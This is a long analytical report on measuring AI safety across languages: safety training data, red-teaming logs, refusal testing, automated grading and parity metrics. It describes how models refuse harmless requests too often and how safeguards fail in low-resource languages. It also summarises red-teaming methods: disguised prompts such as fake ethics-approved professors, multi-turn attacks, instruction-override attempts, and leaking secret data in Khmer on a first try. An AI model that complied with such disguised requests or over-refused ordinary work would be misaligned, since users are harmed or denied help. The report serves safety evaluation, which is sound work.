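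| Average of 16 untrained languages | no | 11.0% → 2.3% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

In Apertus, Yoruba started out much worse than Hausa and finished much better. The obvious difference is that Yoruba was in the training data and Hausa was not. Many of the other untrained languages had a close relative in the data, such as Croatian and Serbian for Bosnian, Portuguese for Galician, and Hindi for Urdu, but Hausa had nothing so close. Krasnodębska and colleagues likewise found that safety training carries over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. Zulu is a partial exception, since Swahili belongs to the same family.

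The experiment also can't show that English data alone would have been enough, because the models were trained on 43 other languages too. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, training only on high-resource languages consistently gave worse results than adding data from other languages.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) helps explain why carry-over is uneven. It tested refusal directions from four languages, which are the internal signals that separate harmful from harmless prompts. The directions from English and Belarusian affected refusals in many languages, while those from Bashkir and Tajik had almost no effect in any, including each other. Even where the English direction works, a model has to recognise a request as harmful before it refuses. Outside English, the models often failed to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and adding more English refusals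 may not fix that.

The objection holds for total counts but not for languages with no data. Adding Hausa to MSafeTemp's training data would have cost little, and its absence probably made a difference. When data is this cheap, a developer has little excuse for leaving out a language it supports. Writing and review by native speakers are still slow and expensive, so counts of those remain a reasonable sign of effort. A high count of either kind doesn't guarantee a safer model. Olmo's harmful compliance in Amharic quadrupled after training that included Amharic, possibly because its Amharic had been too poor to give harmful help before.

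### What a data table needs

The table below shows the fields a developer could fill in for each language, with invented entries for Hausa.

| Field | Entry for Hausa |
|---|---|
| Dialects and scripts | Nigerian dialects in Latin script; none in Ajami, the Arabic-based script |
| Examples by origin | 200 native-authored, 300 culturally adapted, 500 human-translated, 3,000 machine-translated, 8,000 synthetic |
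| Distinct source prompts | 1,400 |
| Weight in safety training | 0.6% |
| Purpose | 7,500 requests to refuse, 4,500 to answer |
| Format | 11,700 single requests, 300 conversations |
| Topics, by origin | Self-harm: 0 native-authored, 40 human-translated, and so on for each topic |
| Preference judgments | 900 by people, 6,000 by automated graders |
| Annotator hours | 180 writing and translating, 130 reviewing |
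| Native review | 1,500 examples, of which two people checked 400 (kappa 0.6) |
| Reused data | 150 of the native-authored examples come from a public dataset |

The number of distinct source prompts shows how much of a total consists of variations on the same few requests. The split by purpose matters because a model whose Hausa examples are all refusals will probably learn to refuse too much in Hausa. For topics, the developer should use a fixed list and enter zero for any topic with no examples, as the EU template requires for moderators. Otherwise, a gap like the one for self-harm would not appear.

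None of these fields requires the developer to publish the examples. A developer that fills in only some of them should start with the counts by origin and the amount of native review, because outsiders can't find out who wrote or checked the Hausa training data, for example, by testing how the model behaves in Hausa.

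## Counting red-teaming work by language

A developer can count safety examples later because they stay in a file, but can only estimate red-teaming hours unless someone wrote them down. Anthropic had to make such an estimate after inviting 405 outsiders to try to get past a set of filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that its researchers divided the usage logs into blocks of time and counted a tester as active in any block in which she sent a query. They set the length of the blocks so that the totals matched the hours that 69 testers had reported in a survey. The estimate ranged from 3,241 to 7,417 hours. With that much uncertainty, a twofold difference between two languages could go unnoticed, so testers need to log their time as they work.

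### What goes into the log

A developer could define a red-teaming hour as one paid hour that a person in a named role spends trying to make one version of a model misbehave, in one language and one harm area. An entry might read "contractor, native Hausa speaker, three hours, Hausa, version 2.1 with filters on, self-harm". If the contractor switches to English partway through, she records the time in English as a separate entry.

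An hour of red-teaming in Hausa by an engineer with translation software is less useful than an hour by a nurse who grew up speaking the language, at least for questions about medicines, so the record includes the tester's role. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that red-teaming employees may have little linguistic or cultural training, and that companies increasingly try to outsource the work, often overseas. The version entry should include whether the filters were on, because either the model or the filters may cause a product to fail outside English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* recommends testing the two separately for that reason.

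The log also needs to separate single requests from conversations, because a hundred hours of testing single requests in Swahili can't replace testing conversations. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) found models on average 71 percent more vulnerable after five turns of an English conversation than after the first. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found that safeguards in low-resource languages worked far better in single requests than in long conversations.

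The definition excludes volunteers and people who earn a bounty for each success. The developer can report how many of them took part and what they found, but it must decide who was really testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later exercise in which researchers counted queries only from users whom the filters had refused more than 5 percent of the time, because the others might have been using their access for something else.

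### Preparation, translation, review and automation

Much red-teaming work happens before or after anyone attacks the model. d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, tried to identify real people in anonymised Google searches. Each verified match took them 3 hours on average, or 1.6 hours excluding planning and strategy. Two developers that did identical work could therefore publish totals that differ by nearly a factor of two if only one counted preparation. Preparation, translation and review should each have their own column.

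Translating English prompts into Hausa is preparation for an attack, and red-teaming hours start when the translator tries the prompts on the model and changes her approach in response to its answers. Some projects can't report translation hours because they pay by the prompt. *TukaBench* (2026), a safety test in seven African languages, hired two native speakers per language to translate and adapt prompts and paid them 50 cents per prompt. A developer that pays this way should publish the number of prompts or ask the translators how long the work took.

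Review means deciding whether an answer was harmful and whether someone has already reported the same fault. It can take longer than the attack. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) gives an example from software security. Claude Opus 4.6 searched the Firefox browser's code for two weeks and produced 112 reports, which led to 22 accepted vulnerabilities. The paper assumes that an expert needs half an hour to two hours per report, so the review would have taken 56 to 224 hours, or up to about ten hours per accepted vulnerability. Automated graders can do some of this work for chatbots, but joint testing by several governments found that their judgments differ from those of human experts in some languages.

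Hours of human work are a poor measure of automated attacks. In a case study in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), a tool ran 674 attacks with 7,727 attempts in about three hours, while its operator only described the goals and reviewed the results. If a developer counted each attempt as five minutes of human work, it could report 644 hours. It makes more sense to report 7,727 automated attempts and, separately, the time the operator spent.

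Counting human and automated red-teaming separately matters most in low-resource languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) notes that qualified testers are scarce for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Automation is most tempting where testers are scarce, but those languages also have the fewest people who can check its results. A combined total could be high even if no Yoruba speaker had ever tried the model.

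### Singapore's regional challenges

The best-documented red-teaming across languages comes from a government. In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence had people test four models for cultural stereotypes, in English and in a language of their own country. The Frontier Model Forum's brief summarizes the exercise as having over 350 participants from nine Asian countries and eliciting more than 1,000 stereotypes, which suggests about three per person. But IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) shows there were two exercises with very different yields.

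| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 308 |
| Countries | 9 | 7 |
| Languages, including English | 9 | 10 |
| Time | half a day | any time over 12 days |
| Answers that testers flagged | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Flagged answers that annotators accepted | 1,335 | 1,887 |
| Accepted answers per participant | 25 | 6 |

The brief seems to have combined the participants of both exercises with the findings of the first. IMDA's own figure for the in-person event is about 30 findings per person. This is probably because nine of the 54 were annotators, one from each country, who didn't test, but readers have to work out these roles themselves, even in a careful report.

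Annotators accepted 49.2 percent of the flagged answers in English and 67.2 percent of those in the regional languages. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that the testers' language skills affected the result. The percentages support this conclusion less than they appear to, because they leave out every attempt that a tester didn't flag. They therefore measure how often annotators agreed with testers rather than how often the models failed. IMDA's staff also judged the English answers while people from each country judged the rest, so stricter judging by IMDA's staff could account for some of the gap.

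The scoring also shaped the findings. A tester earned three points for a success with one prompt, one point for a success with three, and nothing for anything longer, because IMDA wanted short prompts that it could reuse in automated tests. Under these rules, 86 percent of the successes took a single prompt, and the exercise can't show how the models would have behaved in a long conversation.

A second challenge in January 2026 tested whether applications leaked secret data. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), more than 80 testers from 14 countries each spent half of a three-hour session on seven tasks in English and the other half on the same tasks in a regional language. Each country's partner institute nominated five testers, so Khmer got about 7.5 hours of testing, while English, which every tester used, got more than 100.

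IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that one tester needed 58 attempts and 1.09 hours to extract the data in English, but only one attempt, recorded as zero seconds, in Khmer. A log of hours alone would make it look as if the tester had neglected Khmer, when in fact the first attempt had succeeded. This is only one case, and luck may have played a part, since the same prompt sometimes leaked data on one run and not on the next.

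### Local knowledge

Automated attacks can draw on local knowledge if somebody has already collected it. *Anecdoctoring* (Cuevas, Dash and colleagues, 2025) started with 9,815 articles by fact-checkers in the United States and India. Software grouped the false claims in these articles into 501 recurring narratives, and a language model turned each narrative into a request for disinformation. The researchers then counted how often four models complied. The table shows the results for two of those models, both from 2024.

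| Country and language | Articles | Narratives | GPT-4o complied | Llama 3.1 8B complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 2,633 | 109 | 88% | 29% |
| United States, Spanish | 646 | 78 | 88% | 18% |
| India, English | 3,337 | 165 | 88% | 36% |
| India, Hindi | 3,199 | 149 | 95% | 39% |

The differences between languages are small for GPT-4o, perhaps because it had so little defence against these requests in any of them. The content of the narratives differed far more. The people named most often in the American narratives were largely the same in English and Spanish, but none of them were among those named most often in the Indian ones. Testing with only American prompts, whether in English or translated into Hindi, would therefore have missed what Indian fact-checkers were dealing with. For harms like disinformation, the log should record the country as well as the language.

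The method was also not fully automatic. A researcher who knew the language and the country read every request, and four people checked a sample of 200 answers. Fact-checkers had done the most valuable work before the project began, and no developer's log would include their time. Where nobody publishes fact-checks, as in many low-resource languages, a developer would have to pay for that work.

Counting native speakers is an easy way to show how much local knowledge went into the testing. *RedVox* (2026), a safety test for models that take spoken input, lists its participants by language. All the German, Spanish, French and Italian testers were native speakers, but only five of the 18 English testers were. The Frontier Model Forum's brief recommends that native speakers carry out the attacks, but adds that in fields such as chemistry the people who design and grade the tests also need to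 know the subject. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), none of the 22 participants reported working on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science.

### Skill and falling returns

Even among qualified people, time spent is a poor guide to results. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), security professionals looked for weaknesses in a live computer network. They each found between 3 and 13 valid ones, and their active time at the keyboard didn't correlate with success. Most of the 49 distinct weaknesses appeared in only one or two people's reports. If testing chatbots is similar, ten people who each spend ten hours on Hausa will find more weaknesses than one person who spends a hundred, so the report should give the number of testers as well as the hours.

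Further testing also finds fewer new faults as testers run out of easy ones, though how quickly this happens varies. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) tracked an automated agent searching for security holes in several applications. On average, valid findings grew fairly steadily throughout each run, but on one application they began to level off late in a run while false alarms accumulated. A developer that logs findings by date can see whether its English findings have begun to level off too.

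### Figures to publish beside the hours

Four further figures would make the hours much easier to interpret.

**Distinct faults per 100 hours.** *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar measure, unique validated vulnerabilities per unit of time, and reports severity alongside it. Two prompts can be counted as one fault if a single fix stops both. A low rate can mean a safe model or a poor tester, so readers also need the next figure.

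**Share found by native speakers.** This is informative only beside the share of hours that native speakers worked.

Models answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so the **share fixed** should include a fault only after testers have repeated the original prompt and several variants without reproducing the fault. IMDA recommends much the same check for leaks.

**Time to fix.** *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate, partly because it patches newly found weaknesses every 24 hours. A developer that takes two months to fix weaknesses in Hausa couldn't make that argument for its Hausa safeguards.

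Here is how the figures might look for the fictional developer with 8,000 hours of English testing and 100 of Hausa.

| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct faults found | 400 | 40 |
| Faults per 100 hours | 5 | 40 |
| Native speakers' share of hours | 70% | 20% |
| Native speakers' share of faults found | 70% | 50% |
| Faults fixed | 360 (90%) | 10 (25%) |
| Time until half of all faults were fixed | 9 days | not yet reached |

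Testing finds faults eight times as fast in Hausa as in English, so another hour of testing would probably achieve more in Hausa. This doesn't mean the model has eight times as many faults in Hausa, since the English testers found the easy ones long ago. If the developer kept the log, the first 100 hours of English testing would be a fairer comparison.

The native Hausa speakers found 20 faults in 20 hours, and everyone else took 80 hours to find the other 20. If the faults were about equally serious, the developer should hire more native speakers before it pays for more hours from anyone else.

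The last row counts faults that are still open because the average time to fix leaves them out. If the ten Hausa faults the developer fixed had taken five days each, it could truthfully report an average of five days, which sounds better than the English figure, while 30 known faults remained. With that backlog, more testing would mostly make the list longer, so the developer should first pay for people who can fix the faults, for example by writing Hausa safety examples.

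## Measuring refusal quality in each language

The fictional developer's log shows that its testers found faults faster in Hausa than in English. That speed doesn't measure how often a Hausa speaker would run into a fault, because testers choose their own attacks and concentrate on whatever seems to work. To measure refusal quality, the developer needs to give the chatbot a fixed set of requests in every language under the same conditions.

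Suppose it tries 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of its four languages. The table shows the results, with margins of error in percentage points.

| Language | Share of conversations | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 2% (±1.2) | 3% (±1.5) |
| Spanish | 25% | 3% (±1.5) | 4% (±1.7) |
| Hindi | 20% | 6% (±2.1) | 7% (±2.2) |
| Hausa | 5% | 18% (±3.4) | 15% (±3.1) |

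The chatbot helps with more harmful requests and declines more harmless ones in Hausa than in any other language. How reliable these figures are depends on how the developer wrote the requests, ran them and graded the answers.

### Writing the requests

Each harmful request should have a harmless partner that resembles it. For example, a request for help getting into a neighbour's bank account could be paired with a request for help getting back into one's own. A model that refuses both is reacting to the topic or to a few alarming words. Neuwinger and colleagues made such pairs by changing only the dangerous words in a template. The choice of harmless requests matters a great deal, since *TukaBench* found that models often refused nearly half of its harmless prompts, apparently because of unsafe-sounding words.

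To compare languages, the developer needs the same pairs in each one, and translation introduces errors. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examined MultiJail, a widely used set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found noticeable faults in 11 percent of the translations. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", and in another, "roofie a drink" had become "steal a drink". The test may record a failure when a chatbot explains how to warm up a car, even though that answer is harmless.

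Some of the English originals were also harmless, such as one that asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. Zhang and colleagues sorted the prompts with a language model, which rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless. If the fictional developer's harmful set had the same share of harmless requests, it would contain about 71. A chatbot that answered only those would be behaving correctly, but a grader who checked only whether it had answered would record a harmful compliance rate of 14 percent.

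Even a perfect translation of an English test covers only the harms in the original. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies and found that many relied entirely on automatic translation of existing tests. The developer therefore also needs requests about local harms written by native speakers.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind for ten countries, each with one language. One Korean request asks how to defraud tenants under *jeonse*, a system of large lump-sum housing deposits, by forging the property register to hide earlier mortgages. The test covers 25 types of harm common to all ten countries and 25 specific to each. Language models with web search proposed the local types and drafted the requests, and two native speakers per country chose among them. Other models then disguised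 each request in three ways, for example as a message from a professor with ethics approval, which produced 450 prompts per country. The table shows how often five of the ten leading models tested gave harmful help.

| Model | United States | Spain | India (Hindi) | South Korea | UAE | Average of ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.4% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
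| Grok 4.20 | 3.1% | 48.2% | 35.8% | 38.9% | 26.2% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 45.8% | 36.7% | 61.8% | 78.4% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 50.2% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 63.8% | 47.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.8% |

These rates are far higher than ordinary users would see, because Choi and colleagues kept only disguises that had already worked on another model. Two of the three models they used for this screening came from OpenAI and one from Google, which may make GPT and Gemini look worse than their rivals. The design also can't separate the effect of language from that of country. Grok's failures in Spain could come from the Spanish language or from the Spanish subject matter, and telling which would require testing the same local requests in English.

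A developer could use 400 shared pairs and 100 local ones in each language and report the two groups separately. The local group would be too small for fine comparisons, since a rate of 18 percent from 100 requests has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points. But it would show if a chatbot handles translated scams well but local ones badly.

### Running the requests

Because a chatbot's answers vary from run to run, the developer should try each request several times. Zhang and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on 61 configurations of 16 models, at several randomness settings, and collected 1.9 million answers. The answers varied more in low-resource languages than in English. Users can repeat a request, so if a model refuses it nine times out of ten, someone who tries ten times has about a 65 percent chance of getting the answer.

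The developer should therefore publish both the average over ten runs and the share of harmful requests that succeeded at least once. Running the same 500 requests ten times is less informative than running 5,000 different ones once, because much of the uncertainty comes from which requests the developer happened to write.

It should also test both the model alone and the finished product, which includes standing instructions and filters. The table above describes the finished product. Suppose the model alone complied with 10 percent of the harmful requests in English and 20 percent in Hausa. The instructions and filters would then be stopping four-fifths of the failures in English but only a tenth in Hausa. More safety training in Hausa would help, but the filter is the obvious place to start.

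A filter's list of supported languages can't replace this test. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the filter model PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard covers 119, with training data that relies heavily on machine translation from English.

Evaluators should test the finished product with exactly the instructions it receives in users' conversations. Choi and colleagues told every model to answer in the local language, which made the answers easier to compare. Without such an instruction, a model may switch languages. In a test by several governments, one model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English.

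### Margins and averages

The margins in the developer's table come from the usual formula for a 95 percent margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of requests)

For Hausa, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 500), or about 3.4 points either way. The true rate probably lies between 14.6 and 21.4 percent, far above the English rate. The difference between English and Spanish could easily be due to chance. The developer would need about 3,800 harmful requests in each language to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2 and 3 percent. The formula covers only chance in the choice of requests, not errors from bad translations or wrong grades.

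An average can hide the Hausa result completely. Weighted by share of conversations, the developer's harmful compliance is:

0.50 × 2% + 0.25 × 3% + 0.20 × 6% + 0.05 × 18% = 3.85%

This is a fair estimate of the average across conversations if harmful requests are equally common in all four languages. But if the Hausa rate rose from 18 to 30 percent, the average would rise only to 4.45 percent, so the developer should report the worst language's rate alongside any average.

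### Refusing and failing to understand

Some answers neither help nor refuse because they are off topic or incoherent, especially in languages the model handles poorly. If the developer counts these answers as refusals, the model's poor performance in a language can make it look safe.

Suppose the chatbot didn't understand 100 of the 500 harmful Hausa requests, and the graders counted none of its answers to them as compliance. All 90 harmful answers then came from the other 400 requests, a rate of 22.5 percent. The overall rate of 18 percent describes what Hausa speakers get now, but 22.5 percent is a better guide to what they would get if the model's Hausa improved and its safety training didn't.

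*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (October 2026) measured this problem in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The researchers wrote or adapted 400 harmful prompts in English, divided equally among hate speech, dangerous instructions, political manipulation and cultural stereotypes. More than half were new and about Nigeria. A native speaker translated the prompts into Pidgin, and a Yoruba linguist corrected a machine translation into Yoruba. Six models answered every prompt once in each language. Two native speakers per language then judged whether each answer was harmful, whether it was helpful and whether it showed that the model had understood the prompt. The published rates come from a 30 percent sample, or about 120 answers per model and language.

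| Model | English: harmful | English: understood | Yoruba: harmful | Yoruba: understood | Pidgin: harmful | Pidgin: understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 68% | 25% | 28% | 48% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 98% | 6% | 92% | 12% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 50% | 41% | 72% | 23% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 74% | 31% | 31% | 31% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 82% | 11% | 8% | 46% | 50% |
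| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 99% | 1% | 8% | 28% | 87% |

A model may give fewer harmful answers in a language because it doesn't understand the prompts. Qwen3 gave harmful answers least often in Yoruba, but it understood only 8 percent of the Yoruba prompts. In Pidgin, which it mostly understood, it gave harmful answers twice as often as in English. Aya 101 also gave harmful answers much less often in Yoruba than in English. But if all its harmful answers were to prompts it understood, it gave harmful answers to 88 percent of those prompts in English and 89 percent in Yoruba.

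GPT-4o mini had a real safeguard failure in Yoruba. It refused 47 percent of the prompts in English but only 1 percent in Yoruba, and its harmful answers rose from 18 to 41 percent. With 120 answers per language, the margin of error on that 23-point difference is about 11 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood all three languages and gave few harmful answers in any of them, so a model can understand a language well without being less safe in it.

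The comprehension scores also have problems. GPT-4o mini was scored as understanding only half of the English prompts, which can't be right. That half and the 47 percent it refused add up to almost the whole sample, so the annotators probably scored many bare refusals as showing no understanding. Yet they can't have done the same with Gemini, which refused 69 percent of the English prompts and scored 98 percent for comprehension. In Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B's harmful answers outnumbered the prompts it understood. It sometimes repeated the prompt word for word, and a repeated insult may have counted as harmful. The developer's calculation of 22.5 percent would be wrong in such a case.

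Sorting answers into four groups is safer: harmful help, refusals, answers to a different question, and gibberish. The matched pairs can then help check whether the chatbot understood the request. If it sensibly answers the harmless request in a Hausa pair, it probably understood the harmful one too.

Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern in 27 models built for particular countries. Seven of these models gave harmful help with fewer than 35 percent of the prompts, and four of the seven gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers than proper refusals. The ten leading models gave almost no irrelevant or incoherent answers, so incomprehension is now a minor problem for them in the ten languages tested, all of which have more text online than Hausa.

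A developer can also measure how likely a model is to give prewritten replies, instead of collecting free-text answers. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six small models agree with users' false or harmful opinions in 38 languages. The study gave each model two replies, one agreeing and one not, and calculated which the model assigned a higher probability, averaged per token so that length didn't matter. All six favoured the agreeing reply more often in languages such as Khmer and Lao than in widely used ones, by 11 to 36 points. This method works even when a model writes a language badly, but it doesn't show what the model would have written.

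### Grading the answers

Ten runs produce 10,000 answers to grade in each language. Few companies would pay people to read them all, so an automated grader does most of the grading, using a language model to judge whether each answer was safe.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom ran the tests with over 6,000 newly translated prompts, which covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to override the model's instructions. A third model graded the answers, and people with expertise in each language graded them again. The table shows how often the two sets of grades agreed.

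| Language | Human and automated grades agreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 81.1% |
| Telugu | 85.0% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 89.4% |
| Farsi | 91.1% |
| French | 91.7% |
| Korean | 93.3% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay and Swahili | 95% or more each |

The amount of text available in a language evidently doesn't predict how well a grader performs. Japanese has far more text online than Swahili but had the most disagreement. Part of the difference may come from the prompts. Attempts to override instructions caused the most disagreement outside English, and the institutes didn't run them in every language.

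The automated grader's most common error was missing harmful help that came after a warning. One French answer said that removing a shop's security tag without permission was illegal, then explained how to do it with a magnet. The grader also overlooked refusals in Farsi unless they came at the start of the answer. Farsi refusals tend to begin with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt "no" would be impolite. A grader that makes these two errors would underestimate harmful compliance and could also miss refusals of harmless requests.

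Names and places affected grades too. The automated grader accepted an English ballad about Caleb, who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected the Farsi version, whose hero had an Afghan name. Human judges also have to know local rules. One Cantonese prompt was meant to test copyright infringement with T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the reviewers were in Canada, where the copyright had expired.

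Human reviewers judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1 percent of the time on average and the other's 73.7 percent, with every language within about 10 to 15 points of English. Grading errors as common as those in Japanese could create or hide a gap of that size. Most languages also had few human reviewers, and the results come from a single run, so the test provides better evidence about the graders than about the models.

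The developer can correct for known errors. It needs native speakers to regrade a random sample of Hausa answers, which gives the grader's catch rate (the share of harmful answers it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of other answers it flags). Then:

corrected rate = (automated rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If the 18 percent for Hausa had come from a grader with a catch rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, the corrected rate would be (18 − 2) ÷ (70 − 2), or 23.5 percent. The sample must contain enough harmful answers to measure the catch rate well. A random 100 answers from the Hausa test would include fewer than 25 harmful ones, which is too few.

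Newer models are better graders in some tests. GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 83 percent of the answers that Choi and colleagues checked, and on 93 to 97 percent of those that Zhang and colleagues checked. But Zhang and colleagues' reviewers used Google Translate to read the answers in six of the ten languages, so they would have missed any meaning lost in translation.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) tests seven leading models. Its section on 18 languages covers five of them and measures how well they judge whether prompts and other models' answers are safe, not how often they refuse. The results are therefore relevant to models used as graders or filters.

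Ma and colleagues used two collections. In the first, which covers general kinds of harm, language made little difference, and GPT-5.2's F1 scores for judging answers in 17 languages ranged only from 0.75 to 0.77. In the second, which is based on the rules and safety guidelines of particular countries, GPT-5.2 scored 0.76 on English answers but 0.55 on Arabic and Hindi ones, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.49 on English and 0.26 on Arabic. An automated grader that works well on translated requests may fail on requests specific to a country, where the developer most needs it.

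The tables by language also let readers catch a mistake in the report's overall ranking, which gives Grok 4.1 Fast 45.97 percent for multilingual safety, the same as its score for regulatory compliance. The other four models' multilingual safety scores in that ranking are the averages of their results in the language table. The same calculation would give Grok 61.75 percent and move it from last place to fourth.

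### Comparing languages with English

The simplest comparison is the gap in points, or one language's rate minus the English rate. For harmful compliance in Hausa, the gap is 18 − 2 = 16 points, with a margin of about 3.6 points. The gap in over-refusal is 12 points.

The F1 parity ratio that Mukherjee and Mathew suggest for filters, a language's F1 score divided by the English one, also works for a chatbot. To calculate F1, count every harmful request that the chatbot didn't help with as a catch, every one it did help with as a miss, and every harmless one it refused as a false alarm:

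F1 = 2 × catches ÷ (2 × catches + misses + false alarms)

In Hausa, the chatbot has 410 catches, 90 misses and 75 false alarms, so its F1 is 0.83. In English it is 0.98, so the F1 parity ratio is 0.85.

Mukherjee and Mathew also suggest an equalized-odds ratio, which compares the two kinds of error separately and keeps the worse result. It is the smaller of these two numbers:

- lower catch rate ÷ higher catch rate
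- lower false-alarm rate ÷ higher false-alarm rate

For Hausa, the first ratio is 82 ÷ 98, or 0.84, and the second is 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2. The equalized-odds ratio is the smaller of the two, 0.2. A value of 1 would mean perfect equality. Mukherjee and Mathew consider that practically impossible and treat the ratio as a rough guide.

| Compared with English | Gap in harmful compliance | F1 parity ratio | Equalized-odds ratio |
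|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1 point | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | 4 points | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Hausa | 16 points | 0.85 | 0.20 |

All three measures rank the languages the same way, but they give very different impressions of how serious the problem is. The F1 parity ratio makes Hausa look almost as good as English. The ratio also depends on the share of requests that are harmful. If only 1 percent were harmful, as might happen in real use, it would fall from 0.85 to 0.25 at the same error rates, because false alarms would far outnumber catches. It also counts gibberish in reply to a harmful request as a catch.

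The equalized-odds ratio is more sensitive to differences in over-refusal than to differences in handling harmful requests. For over-refusal it compares failure rates (3 and 15 percent), but for harmful requests it compares the rates of correct refusal (98 and 82 percent). Using failure rates for harmful requests as well would give 2 ÷ 18, or 0.11, instead of 0.84.

The ratio between two failure rates is unstable when the rates are small. In Choi and colleagues' test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave harmful help with about two of the 450 American prompts and 41 of the 450 from the UAE, a ratio of about 20. One more American failure would have lowered the ratio to 14, and one fewer would have raised it to 41, but the gap of nearly 9 percentage points would hardly have changed. GPT-5.4 failed only 1.6 times as often on the UAE prompts as on the American ones, but its gap was 23 points. By the ratio,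 Claude would seem much less fair than GPT-5.4, although it was much safer in both countries. Mistral Large 3 had almost equal failure rates for the two countries because it helped with nearly every prompt.

The same thing happens with over-refusal. Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview in English and Korean give an equalized-odds ratio of about 0.4, close to the fictional developer's score for Hindi. But the difference between English and Korean is perhaps four refusals in 8,000 answers.

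A developer should report both error rates in each language first, then the gaps in percentage points with their margins of error. A ratio can be a useful supplement when neither rate is close to zero.

### Why safeguards weaken

A gap doesn't show what caused it. The model may be less safe in that language, or some of the requests may be harder there because of a bad translation or an unfamiliar idea. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to distinguish a weak student from a difficult question. Their model of the chance that an answer is safe is:

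P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is how safe the model is in general, and δ is how much that changes in a given language. The difficulty terms are β, how hard the request is to handle safely in English; γ, the added difficulty of the language; and τ, the added difficulty of that request in that language. The number α measures how sharply the request separates safe models from unsafe ones, and σ turns the result into a probability.

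The researchers looked most closely at τ. In Javanese, 44 percent of the requests were harder than in English even after accounting for the general effect of the language. The share was 34 percent in Swahili and 17 to 27 percent in the other seven languages. The hardest combinations more often concerned theft and weapons than abstract subjects such as discrimination. Most of the variation in τ remains unexplained. Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of it, although bad translations caused some of the most extreme cases. Native speakers reviewed 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to American social security numbers.

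Zhang and colleagues also found that English had the highest failure rate in 22 of the 61 configurations, including every version of Grok and DeepSeek tested. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22 percent of the harmful prompts in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali, and few of the safe answers came from failing to understand the prompt. But in Choi and colleagues' test, the newer Grok 4.20 did far better on American prompts than on any others. The two tests used different versions of Grok and different kinds of prompt, so a developer can't assume that a gap found in one test will appear in another, or even be in the same direction.

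*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) looked inside open models for the causes of uneven refusal rates. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9 percent in mid-resource ones and 43.9 percent in low-resource ones. They still answered harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they hadn't stopped functioning. In most of the 23 languages, the researchers could also tell harmful requests from harmless ones fairly reliably by reading the models' internal signals. The information needed to refuse was apparently present in the models but didn't reliably lead to refusals.

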